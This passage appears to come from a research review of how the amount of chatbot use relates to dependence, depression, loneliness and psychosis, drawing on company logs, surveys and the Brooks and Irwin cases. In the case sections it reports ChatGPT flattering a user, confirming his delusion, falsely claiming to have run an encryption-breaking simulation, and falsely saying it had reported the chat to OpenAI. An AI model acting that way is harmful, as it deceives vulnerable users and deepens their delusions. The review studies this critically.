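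They concentrated on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The team included anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users for voice messages on any single day, then followed that person for the rest of the three-month study. The main results cover the roughly 6,000 of these people who held more than 80% of their conversations in English.

For most of the 6,000 users, any given cue was very rare, often appearing in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly among the tenth of users who showed them most, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues conclude that a few users account for a disproportionate share of emotional use.

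This last tenth was defined differently from the top tenth in the trial. Phang and colleagues ranked people in the trial by time, but ranked people on the platform by how often a cue appeared, with a new ranking for each cue. The tenth who most often sought comfort may be different people from the tenth who received the most pet names, and neither group necessarily talked the longest. The platform result shows that emotional use is unevenly spread among heavy users, but it isn't a dose-response curve.

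Heavy voice users produced more emotional cues than a random sample of voice users, and some cues were more than twice as common. Long conversations inflate such comparisons because a single match marks the whole conversation, and a longer one has more chances of a false match. When the team corrected for this in the trial data, the heaviest users scored somewhat lower but the overall pattern remained. In a survey of 1,743 heavy users and 2,333 others, the two groups' answers differed much less than their conversations did. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not. The survey may have missed many of the most attached users because it was voluntary and appeared only on the website, whereas voice mode had started on phones.

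The team also looked for change over time in heavy users with at least 14 days of use. They fitted a line to each user's daily share of conversations that contained a given cue. Most lines were flat or falling, and a minority rose. This is some evidence against general escalation, because rising lines should have been common if accumulated exposure steadily drew most people into more emotional use.

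The evidence would be stronger if the team had followed people from their first conversation. They began following each person only after an exceptionally busy day, so any earlier escalation had already happened, and people tend to return to their usual behaviour after an unusual peak. The team also measured emotional conversations as a share of all conversations, so the measure would show no change for someone who went from two emotional conversations a day out of four to ten out of twenty.

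The two halves of the project show why a correlation in usage logs may not be causal. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, text conversations contained as many emotional cues as voice conversations, or more. Phang and colleagues think that people who want emotional conversations choose voice. People who want emotional support may well also choose to talk for longer.

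### Judging dependence without counting hours

Some researchers don't use time as a sign of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion or wrote a message to a partner that the user seemed ready to send word for word.

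They also had a language model rate how far each user relied on Claude, from "none" to "severe". They instructed it that "Extensive use does not equal dependency" and told it to consider what happens when the AI is unavailable. Long conversations, repeated sessions and questions about many areas of life don't count as evidence of dependency on their own. The rating would be "severe" for someone who panics during an outage or can't choose lunch without asking Claude, and "none" for someone who uses it all day but isn't bothered when it goes offline.

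Because the definition of dependence leaves out hours of use, researchers can test whether the two are linked. Sharma and colleagues could not test this themselves, because they analysed each conversation in isolation and did not know how often anyone used Claude. Their instructions also made the amount of use part of the severity rating. They told the model to treat frequency and pattern as a primary consideration, and listed returning several times in a day about the same problem as one sign of moderate reliance. The model could detect such returns from a single transcript only if the user mentioned them.

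Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The same amount of time with the same model can therefore be a very different exposure depending on the topic.

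The potential for disempowerment rose with each step in rated reliance. Some of that link may come from the method, since the same model made both ratings from the same transcript. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but this is a lenient test with only four levels, because a rating of "moderate" would pass where a person had chosen "severe".

Among the worst conversations the paper describes, one group of severely reliant users exchanged between 40 and more than 300 messages with Claude in a conversation. In most of the conversations that risked distorting someone's view of reality, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. This fits the idea that session length matters for delusion. But the paper doesn't compare these lengths with those of ordinary conversations, and a longer conversation contains more text in which a classifier could find a problem.

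In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) object on principle to defining overreliance by the amount of emotional support, because someone would have to decide how much is too much. They say reliance becomes overreliance when it turns compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They list 14 behaviours, drawn from earlier research, that may indicate overreliance, such as treating the AI as a genuine companion or letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified. They list 35 possible harms separately, to keep the behaviours distinct from their consequences.

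The team then coded 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, and at least one harm in 10.5% (12 people). The 63% is less worrying than it sounds, because sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a companion made up over 60% of all coded behaviour, and many people do both without ill effect.

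The link between behaviour and harm is hard to interpret because the list of behaviours includes "emotional dependence" and the list of harms includes "dependency", so the two naturally occur together. The conversations also came from volunteers, and people who were ashamed of theirs probably did not donate them.

Compulsively returning to the chatbot, the behaviour closest to problematic use, appeared only once, and none of the language models that the team tested as detectors found it. This is not surprising, because people rarely announce that they are returning compulsively. The evidence would be in when they open the app, so timing data may be necessary for detecting overreliance even though time may be a poor way to define it. Only 63 of the donors' files had usable timestamps, and half of those histories covered less than about two and a half hours.

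The detectors did better on 12 of the other 13 behaviours, so in principle a company could use them to watch for overreliance without counting hours. But a larger share of their alarms would be false in real use, because the test sets contained one positive message for every four negative ones and most of these behaviours are far rarer in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of positive messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a test set like these, 82% of its alarms would be right. If only 1% of real messages were positive, 15% would be. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't apply to natural use, and they recommend responding to recurring combinations of behaviour, not to single messages.

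### Concentration of risk in a small group

Five of the 114 chat histories contained 61% of all the messages in which Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance. This resembles OpenAI's finding, but it partly reflects how much each person wrote. The typical donor contributed 47 messages, counting both sides of the conversation, but a few very long histories raised the average to 439. Someone with thousands of messages can have a hundred that show signs of overreliance without having an unusually high proportion of them.

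Among histories with at least one sign of overreliance, longer ones tended to have a lower rate per message. The median history had signs in 25% of the user's messages, but the rate was only 13.6% when all the messages in these histories were pooled. This isn't good evidence that risk falls with use, because very short histories enter the comparison only if their rate is high. A history with four messages from the user, for example, must have a rate of at least 25% to be included. But the lower rates in longer histories do mean that the concentration in five histories isn't evidence that each message becomes riskier as use accumulates.

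Anthropic's figures count conversations, so they can't show whether risk is concentrated in a few people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if Claude's rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have a severe potential to distort reality. They could come from 76,000 people who each had one bad conversation, or from 7,600 people who each had ten. A limit on individual use might help the second group a lot but the first group hardly at all.

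If harm does fall mainly on a small group, it will be hard to detect in ordinary trials. Suppose one user in a thousand suffers serious harm. A trial with 981 participants would include about one such person on average, and would have a 37% chance of including none. For this reason, Phang and colleagues recommend studying the heaviest users directly. Researchers would then need to compare them with people who are similar in other ways but use AI less, and such people may be hard to find.

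### What the logs leave out

A company's logs cover only its own service. Someone who asks ChatGPT about work for ten minutes and then talks to a Replika partner for three hours appears in OpenAI's records as a light user. This can make the dose-response curve look too flat, as bets on foreign websites may have done in the Norwegian gambling data. Someone who switches services will also seem to have cut down.

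Logs also omit most of what happens in people's lives. One donor in the taxonomy study turned to Replika after learning that his wife of 20 years had been unfaithful. The chatbot responded by asking about his name, and he was furious. Nguyen and colleagues could separate his distress at the reply from his distress at the affair because he described both. A count of his minutes would show only that he was using a companion app and was very upset.

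Outcomes outside the chat are harder still to measure. Sharma and colleagues found people who regretted sending messages that Claude had written, but only because those people said so later in the same conversation. Others may have regretted it without telling Claude, or never realised that anything was wrong. Users' ratings don't supply this missing information. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which people appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

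Linking logs to surveys can recover some of this information. Phang and colleagues had both survey answers and conversation data for around 400 heavy users, and those who called ChatGPT a friend produced more emotional cues. But all the answers came from one survey in November 2024, so they can't show whether the friendship or the heavy use came first. The survey also missed people who had already stopped using ChatGPT. An inactive account may belong to someone who got better, switched to another chatbot or is in hospital.

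## Surveys of how often people use AI and how they fare

Company logs leave out people who use a rival's chatbot or none at all. Surveys can reach both groups and ask about their health, but most measure the dose with a single question about frequency. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening would answer "every day", while someone who spends the same seven hours a week in one Saturday night session would answer "about once a week". A person who asks for one recipe each Sunday would also answer "about once a week".

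### Depression among daily users

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, analysed an online survey of 20,847 people conducted in April and May 2025. About 10.3% used AI at least once a day. Respondents also completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often they had experienced each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Total scores range from 0 to 27, and a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression.

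Daily users had 29% higher odds than less frequent users and non-users of scoring 10 or more (95% confidence interval 15% to 46%). About 26% of the less frequent users and non-users scored that high, and 29% higher odds would raise that share to about 31%. The percentage increase in the share is smaller than the increase in odds because the outcome is common.

The team also compared average scores, adjusting for age, income and other background factors. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than non-users (0.55 to 1.62), and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37). A one-point difference is equivalent to one symptom becoming one step more frequent. The intervals overlap too much for the lower figure to suggest that using AI several times a day is safer than using it once.

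Heavy internet use in general doesn't seem to explain the result, because AI use had no correlation with social media use (0.00) and adjusting for social media use changed little. But the social media measure may be faulty, since it classed only 20% of respondents as daily users, which looks very low. Perlis and colleagues consider their findings equally consistent with harm from AI, with reverse causation, and with neither.

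### Seven answers converted into sessions

The survey offered seven answers, from "never" to "multiple times a day". The steps between these answers differ greatly in size, so a graph that spaces them equally has the same error as the early gambling graphs.

| Answer | People | Rough sessions a month | Position if equally spaced from 0 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 11,338 | 0 | 0 |
| Once or twice | 2,891 | Less than 1 | 15 |
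| About once a month | 1,227 | 1 | 30 |
| About once a week | 1,407 | 4 | 45 |
| Multiple times a week | 1,832 | 13 | 60 |
| Every day | 1,053 | 30 | 75 |
| Multiple times a day | 1,099 | 90 | 90 |

*The conversion is a guess. It assumes that "once or twice" means once or twice ever, and that "multiple times" means three.*

The step from daily use to several times a day takes up a sixth of the axis if the answers are equally spaced, but two thirds if they are spaced by number of sessions. Spacing by sessions also puts the five lowest answers, which 90% of respondents gave, in the first 14% of the axis.

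The change of scale affects whether a straight line fits. With equal spacing, the best line starting at the non-users' average predicts scores 0.86 points above that average for daily use and 1.03 for several times a day, both well within the confidence intervals. When the axis shows sessions, the best line predicts 0.36 and 1.08. The 0.36 is below the interval for daily users, because a straight line can't rise by a whole point over the first 30 sessions and then stay level for the next 60. A plateau at about 0.96 points fits both groups on either scale.

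A plateau fits the data at least as well as a line, but how much better depends on a guess about what "multiple times a day" means. Like the open-ended top band in the gambling surveys, this answer has no single correct position on the graph. If it usually means twice a day, the best line predicts 0.55 for daily users, which is at the edge of the interval. If it usually means ten times, the line fits even worse than before.

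Even a real plateau in the data wouldn't prove that the effect of AI levels off. About 48% of daily users used AI for work, compared with 10% of everyone else. If only personal sessions raised the risk of depression, work sessions would increase how often people used AI without raising their depression scores. Scores would then level off as use increased, even if each personal session added the same amount of risk.

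### What people use AI for

Perlis and colleagues found that personal use of AI was associated with depression scores 0.31 points higher (0.10 to 0.52), but they found no significant association for work or school use.

This helps explain an apparently conflicting result from China. Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Frequency*, surveyed 3,283 university students, mostly in Guangxi, and found no association between frequency of use and depressive symptoms after adjusting for family background and other factors (β = −0.016). But they asked how often students used AI for study or work, which didn't predict depression in the American survey either. The students also averaged 4.27 on a five-point scale that ended at "almost every day", and with so many near the top, the survey had little chance of detecting a gradient.

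The purpose of use mattered more, although the associations were small. Students who used AI to find information or translate had slightly fewer depressive symptoms, and those who used it for writing, programming or companionship had slightly more. Programming involves little emotional contact with a chatbot, so intimacy can't explain the whole pattern. Students who are struggling may be more likely to have AI write their essays and code.

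Cao and colleagues suggest that frequency of use had no overall association with symptoms because two opposite associations offset each other. Frequent users felt more competent with AI, which was associated with fewer symptoms, but they also felt more anxious when they couldn't use it, which was associated with more symptoms. This explanation depends on the order of events. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that a survey taken at one time can't establish that order. A student who is anxious about most things will probably also agree with "When I cannot use AI, I feel anxious".

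Another Chinese survey, *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students*, found that depression correlated weakly with using chatbots for company (r = 0.17) and hardly at all with using them for learning (r = 0.02). The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a similar pattern among young adults, with more depression and anxiety in those who used AI for emotional support and less in those who used it for learning.

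Comparisons by purpose of use may be even more vulnerable to reverse causation than comparisons by frequency. A depressed person has an obvious reason to seek emotional support from AI, but no particular reason to ask it for a translation.

### Companionship among older adults in Guangzhou

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) found that older people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not. It surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over, of whom 168 had used AI for company or reassurance in the past three months. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, these users scored about 1.2 points lower than the others after adjustment. The gap was 1.6 points among people with relatively few friends and relatives to turn to, and 0.7 among those with relatively many.

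A gap of 1.2 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is suspiciously large. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI for two weeks changed loneliness by only 0.1 standard deviations, and in the opposite direction. Much of the gap could arise because the non-users would include older people who tried a chatbot, found no comfort in it and stopped, just as the non-drinkers in alcohol studies can include former drinkers.

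Among the 168 users, frequency of use made no detectable difference to loneliness. Loneliness changed by 0.03 points with each step up in frequency (less than weekly, one to four days a week, five or more days a week). The confidence interval ran from −0.27 to 0.34, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes also found no direct link between amount of use and loneliness among 404 regular users of companion chatbots. In their model, loneliness was instead associated with neuroticism, social network size and problematic use.

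### Psychosis risk and suicidal thoughts

Two surveys of more serious symptoms found them associated mainly with heavy use. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) used a questionnaire to screen young American adults for early signs of psychosis, such as distressing unusual beliefs. A high score is a reason for a clinical assessment, not a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. People with high scores were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but those who used it did so more often than other users.

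| Measure of dose among 846 AI users | Lower risk | Elevated risk | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 (1.71–3.83) |
| Starts six or more conversations on a day of use | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 (1.36–3.25) |
| Typical session over 30 minutes | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (0.84–2.08) |

Few surveys measure both frequency and session length, and in this one only frequency had a clear association. The result doesn't rule out harm from long sessions, because only 95 people typically used AI for more than 30 minutes at a time and the interval includes a doubling of the odds. The top category also combines people who chat for 40 minutes with people who chat all night.

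These comparisons did not adjust for age, income or other symptoms. Psychosis risk correlated most strongly with using AI for emotional support (r = 0.33), and less with using it to automate tasks (0.15) or to learn (0.14). Some people may therefore use AI often partly because they were already distressed.

*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 about how often they used AI to deal with mental health concerns. About 35% did so at least one day a week. People who had thought about suicide in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI this often (odds ratio 1.03, 0.78 to 1.36), but they were more likely to be among the 99 heavy users (odds ratio 2.42, 1.49 to 3.95).

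That pattern resembles a threshold and may even be J-shaped. The figure for any use includes the heavy users, so the light users were probably slightly less likely than non-users to report suicidal thoughts. Symptoms of depression or anxiety, by contrast, were associated with any use (1.71), and the estimate for heavy use was similar (1.58) but not statistically significant. There were only 99 heavy users, so chance could explain some of the difference between the two patterns.

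The definition of heavy use was also broad. Anyone who discussed their problems with AI every day qualified, even for five minutes. So did people who did this for at least 30 minutes on five or six days a week, or at least an hour on three or four. The abstract, however, describes people who spend hours discussing their problems. Stricter definitions gave results in the same direction.

Ueda and colleagues were predicting who uses AI, not who becomes suicidal, and people in the worst distress may use it more because they have the most to talk about. The survey does suggest that heavy use could do harm by leading people to see mental health professionals less. Among heavy users who had ever seen one, 51% reported going less often since they started using AI for support, compared with 24% of lighter users. Some may have gone less often because they felt better, and 12% of the heavy users reported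 going more often.

### Frequency and critical thinking

For *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed and interviewed 666 people about AI use and critical thinking. More frequent users, especially young ones, had weaker critical thinking, according to *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (Dolan, 2025). Gerlich attributed this largely to cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving mental work to a tool.

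The main statistical methods, analysis of variance and correlation, can't establish a threshold below which AI use is safe for critical thinking. Analysis of variance tests whether the averages of several groups differ. If light users scored 60, moderate users 58 and heavy users 50, it could detect the difference, but a smooth curve would fit those averages as well as a threshold would. Correlation and the straight lines that Fang and colleagues fitted can't reveal a threshold either. To find one, a researcher would have to test whether a curve with a flat section fits the data better than a straight line or a smooth curve, and then check the result in a new sample.

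According to IFLScience, Gerlich also relied on self-reported measures and called for experiments. Self-reports can easily mislead here. In the Guangxi survey, for example, frequent users rated their own AI literacy slightly higher, including their ability to judge whether AI output is reliable. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence on critical thinking contradictory. They find stronger support for a narrower claim, based on a few experiments in which people who had used a chatbot for one task did worse on later ones.

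### Heavy use counted as a symptom

Another problem with studies of dependence is that some scales count heavy use as part of the harm. Diel and colleagues found that researchers usually adapt questionnaires about internet, smartphone or social media addiction, or write new ones. The new ones often list symptoms such as craving, withdrawal and tolerance (needing more and more of something).

Suppose a dependence scale averages six items rated from 1 to 5, and two of them concern how much a person uses AI or how far that use has grown. A programmer who starts using AI all day at work might go from 1 to 5 on those two items and stay at 1 on the other four. The average would rise from 1.0 to 2.3 without any distress or loss of control. In a survey of many such programmers, dependence scores would rise steeply with hours of use, but only because the scores partly measure use.

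Diel and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. Dependence this common is probably not much like an addiction. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* found that students with higher dependence scores were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which predicted less anxiety. The researchers suspect their scale partly identified students who were actively engaged in their work.

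People also see heavy use as part of dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 whether they felt dependent on AI chatbots. On existing scales, the 74 who agreed did not score as dependent. Feeling dependent correlated more strongly with frequency of use (0.53) than with using chatbots to manage feelings (0.35). When participants described dependence in their own words, they mentioned constant use, saving effort and delegating tasks.

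A better approach is to measure use and dependence separately, as Chen and colleagues did in Guangzhou. Their four dependence items covered experiences such as feeling unsettled when the app was unavailable and finding it hard to stop, and none covered the amount of use. Each extra point of dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness, even among people who used AI equally often.

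This removes the overlap with frequency but not with distress. One item was "When I feel upset, I rely on talking with AI to calm myself". Lonely people are probably upset more often and so more likely to agree.

### Loneliness before and after chatbot use

A panel study asks the same people the same questions repeatedly, so researchers can test whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use, the reverse, or both. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, each of the four surveys asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months.

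People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next. Increased use also predicted greater isolation four months later, which is consistent with a vicious circle. But the surveys measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

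The average frequency of social use did not change significantly over the year, though it should have risen if the circle were strong for most people. That average could still hide a strong effect in a minority, and only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

*Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* (Association for Psychological Science, 2026) reports that even small increases in use made a difference to loneliness in this study. That would be evidence against a high threshold below which use has no effect on loneliness. It isn't strong evidence of a linear relationship, though, because two adjacent survey answers about frequency may be far apart in sessions or minutes.

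Other surveys that followed people over time had mixed results. Huang and colleagues, as described by Diel and colleagues, surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, apparently because some teenagers used it to escape their problems, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. With only two surveys, it is hard to separate a change over time from a lasting difference between people, such as a tendency to worry. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots were later slightly less lonely. They were also more socially anxious, and social anxiety predicted more loneliness.

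*Living with AI Companions* reports on a panel of Character.AI users surveyed twice, about a year apart. More intense use in the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being in the second (β = −0.03, p = 0.51). It did predict continued intense use, which was associated with lower well-being, and the researchers interpret this as a small indirect association (−0.03, p = 0.025). But they measured continued use and later well-being in the same survey, so the same result would appear if people became depressed in the tenth month and turned to Character.AI in the eleventh.

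The panel offers better evidence about how use changes. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the second survey, the number who described the chatbots as companions rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots more intensely at the start also used them more for companionship a year later, even after adjustment for their earlier companionship use. This suggests that heavy use can become more emotional over time, whereas OpenAI's logs showed mostly flat or falling trends over three months. Some of the rise may be due to who remained, since only 37% of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using Character.AI.

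Surveys taken four or twelve months apart can detect slow changes in friendships and habits. They are poorly suited to detecting delusions, which may develop over days or weeks, and someone in crisis is unlikely to fill in the next questionnaire.

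## Case reports of harm after intensive use

Chat transcripts and medical histories can show how a delusion develops day by day, but only in the people they describe. The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could take down the internet, and that he had to warn the world.

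### Allan Brooks's 300 hours

Brooks gave his entire chat history to The New York Times, whose account also appears in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. He talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, an average of 14.3 hours a day. The heaviest user in the MIT–OpenAI trial used it for about 13 hours in a month. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT generated more than a million, in more than 5,000 exchanges.

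The 300 hours probably include many pauses. Reading everything ChatGPT wrote and typing everything Brooks wrote would take about 107 hours at ordinary speeds (240 words a minute for reading and 40 for typing). The formula OpenAI used in its trial counts at most one minute per message, so 5,000 exchanges of two messages each would total at most 167 hours. Depending on its method, a study could record the same three weeks as 107, 167 or 300 hours. Even the lowest figure averages about five hours a day.

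Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 for recipes, emails and advice during his divorce, apparently without trouble. The dates below come from the Times account and from time-stamped messages in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), part of his lawsuit against OpenAI.

| Date in May 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 May, afternoon | Brooks asks ChatGPT to explain pi |
| 6 May, about midnight | He asks if he sounds delusional, and the reply is "not even remotely crazy" |
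| About 11 May | He names the chatbot Lawrence |
| 13 May, 2:56 a.m. | ChatGPT assures him that he has cracked encryption keys and that this is not role play |
| 19 May | He tells ChatGPT that his brother thinks he has some sort of mania |
| 24 May | ChatGPT's replies now treat the discovery as unreal |

ChatGPT was calling Brooks's ideas revolutionary within eight hours of the question about pi, but his own conviction grew more slowly. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. When he wanted proof, it claimed to have run a simulation that broke industry-standard encryption. Brooks then saw the discovery as an emergency as well as a business idea, and he wrote to the US National Security Agency and other organisations. Almost nobody answered, which ChatGPT presented as evidence that the discovery was serious and that a security agency was probably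 watching him.

His lawyers describe the delusional thoughts first and then say he "started to spend over ten hours per day" on ChatGPT. But he averaged 14.3 hours a day, so his use is unlikely to have built up gradually. If he had used ChatGPT for only five hours a day in the first five days, he would have needed more than 17 hours a day for the rest. The heavy use and the delusion probably developed almost together, so we can't tell from the record which came first.

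During the same period, Brooks also skipped meals, slept less and used more cannabis. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chats, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She counted his long hours of chatting among those signs and noted that cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks doubts that cannabis played a part, since he had smoked it for decades without psychological problems. However, a therapist who began seeing him in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

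Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also analysed the transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), using classifiers that OpenAI had released as part of its research with MIT. *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* (Landymore) reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that these percentages come from a sample of 200 messages.

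These figures are the closest thing to a measure of intensity in the case. They suggest that Brooks received many messages and that his exposure per message was strong. But a single pooled percentage can't show whether ChatGPT became more agreeable over time, and there is no comparable figure for ordinary conversations about recipes or mathematics.

The delusion ended when Brooks described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. He then confronted ChatGPT, which eventually conceded. Some of his recorded use came afterward. Adler found that ChatGPT falsely told Brooks it had reported the conversation to OpenAI, and that Brooks came back hours later to ask about the report's status. That later use counts toward his cumulative exposure but can't have caused the delusion, which had already ended.

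OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to distress (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) groups his suit with several others, and in the available case documents the courts have not yet decided who was responsible.

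### Message counts in Jacob Irwin's lawsuit

In another lawsuit, Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) gives a clearer history of how one person's use changed. This is a separate document from the one in Brooks's case. Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, used ChatGPT for about two years before he came to believe that he had found a way to travel faster than light. Everything in this table is his lawyers' allegation.

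| Period | Use of ChatGPT | Events |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to March 2025 | 10–20 messages a day, about work | A difficult breakup in December |
| April to mid-May | About 50 messages where there had been 20 | Conversations turn to feelings and theories of physics |
| 18–19 May | 467 messages in 48 hours | By 18 May he has announced his discovery, and he has not slept in days |
| 21–22 May | 1,460 messages in 48 hours | He is about to publish a paper on it |
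| 26 May | Not stated | Hospital admission for "mania/psychosis" |
| 28 June | Apparently none for about a month | Readmission with increased delusional thoughts |

The peak of 730 messages a day averages one every two minutes around the clock. It can't have created the belief, because Irwin had announced his discovery at least three days earlier. The smaller rise in April and May is a more plausible cause, since it came as the beliefs were forming. But it also followed a breakup and coincided with changes to ChatGPT. That April, OpenAI introduced a stronger memory feature and acknowledged that an update had made the model too sycophantic.

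A psychiatrist who saw Irwin in June diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder, "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". Irwin's lawyers say he had no earlier psychiatric incidents. The diagnosis is stronger evidence than a relative's impression, but the psychiatrist inferred the cause from one patient's history.

The lawyers' message counts are not fully consistent. They put his normal use at 10–20 messages a day in one place and 5 in another. They also give a total of more than 3,505 messages without saying what period it covers. The two 48-hour bursts account for 1,927 of those, so the total seems too low to include two years of daily use. The counts for the bursts are specific enough to be useful, but his increase over normal use could be from about 37-fold to 146-fold, depending on which figure for normal use is right.

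### The 185 reports to a support group

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger collection of accounts. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them, gathered these through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and accounts with too little detail, the researchers had 95 reports from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. A pair of raters with clinical experience coded each report.

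Of the 185 reports, 102 (55%) involved delusions, most often with grandiose beliefs, and 42 (23%) involved intensive use. Intensive use meant use during most waking hours, or repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight. This definition would include someone who talks to a chatbot all night every Saturday but not someone who talks to one for an hour every evening.

Some of the other 77% may also have used chatbots intensively. The form for relatives and friends had no question about hours, so the raters could record intensive use only if the writer mentioned it. They still recorded it in 31% of those accounts, compared with 15% of first-hand ones. Relatives and friends may notice all-night use more readily than users do, or may write mainly about the most severe cases.

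The data on duration of use are just as incomplete, with only 64 reports giving a figure. The median was 12 months, which Morrin and colleagues think suggests that risk may emerge over sustained use. But the median doesn't measure how much people used chatbots during those months. Brooks and Irwin had each been using ChatGPT for about two years, yet their use changed drastically over a few weeks. The median is also limited by how long chatbots have been available.

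### Why the reports can't give a risk per hour

To calculate a risk per hour, researchers would need two totals:

risk per hour = extra cases caused by use ÷ total hours of use

The reports can't establish how many people chatbots harmed or the total hours of chatbot use. An unknown number of harmed people never found the form, and some who did might have become ill without a chatbot. The total hours would have to include use by people who weren't harmed, but the form was only for people reporting harm.

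The number of coincidental cases could be large. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users. If, for illustration, 20 in every 100,000 people had a first psychotic episode each year regardless of AI, about 180,000 of those users would have one. Many would probably have talked to ChatGPT in the preceding weeks. Any realistic rate would produce thousands of cases that look like harm from AI.

A comparison group would help, even without exact hours, because the same 185 reports fit a wide range of odds ratios. Suppose 10% of all chatbot users met the definition of intensive use. If the 42 recorded cases were the only intensive users among the 185, intensive users would have 2.6 times the odds of other users of appearing in the collection. If 1% of all users met the definition, the figure would be 29. If about half of the 143 people with no record of intensive use had also used chatbots intensively,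 the two figures would rise to about 14 and 155.

The collection may also over-represent heavy users, because relatives are more likely to blame a chatbot if they saw someone talking to it all night. This could happen even if heavy use doesn't cause the illness.

### Heavy use as a symptom

One psychiatrist reported that patients' conversations with ChatGPT "increased whenever they relapsed", and suggested monitoring use to predict relapse. The psychiatrist was among 218 members of South Korea's psychiatric association who gave substantive answers about their experiences with generative AI for *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026).

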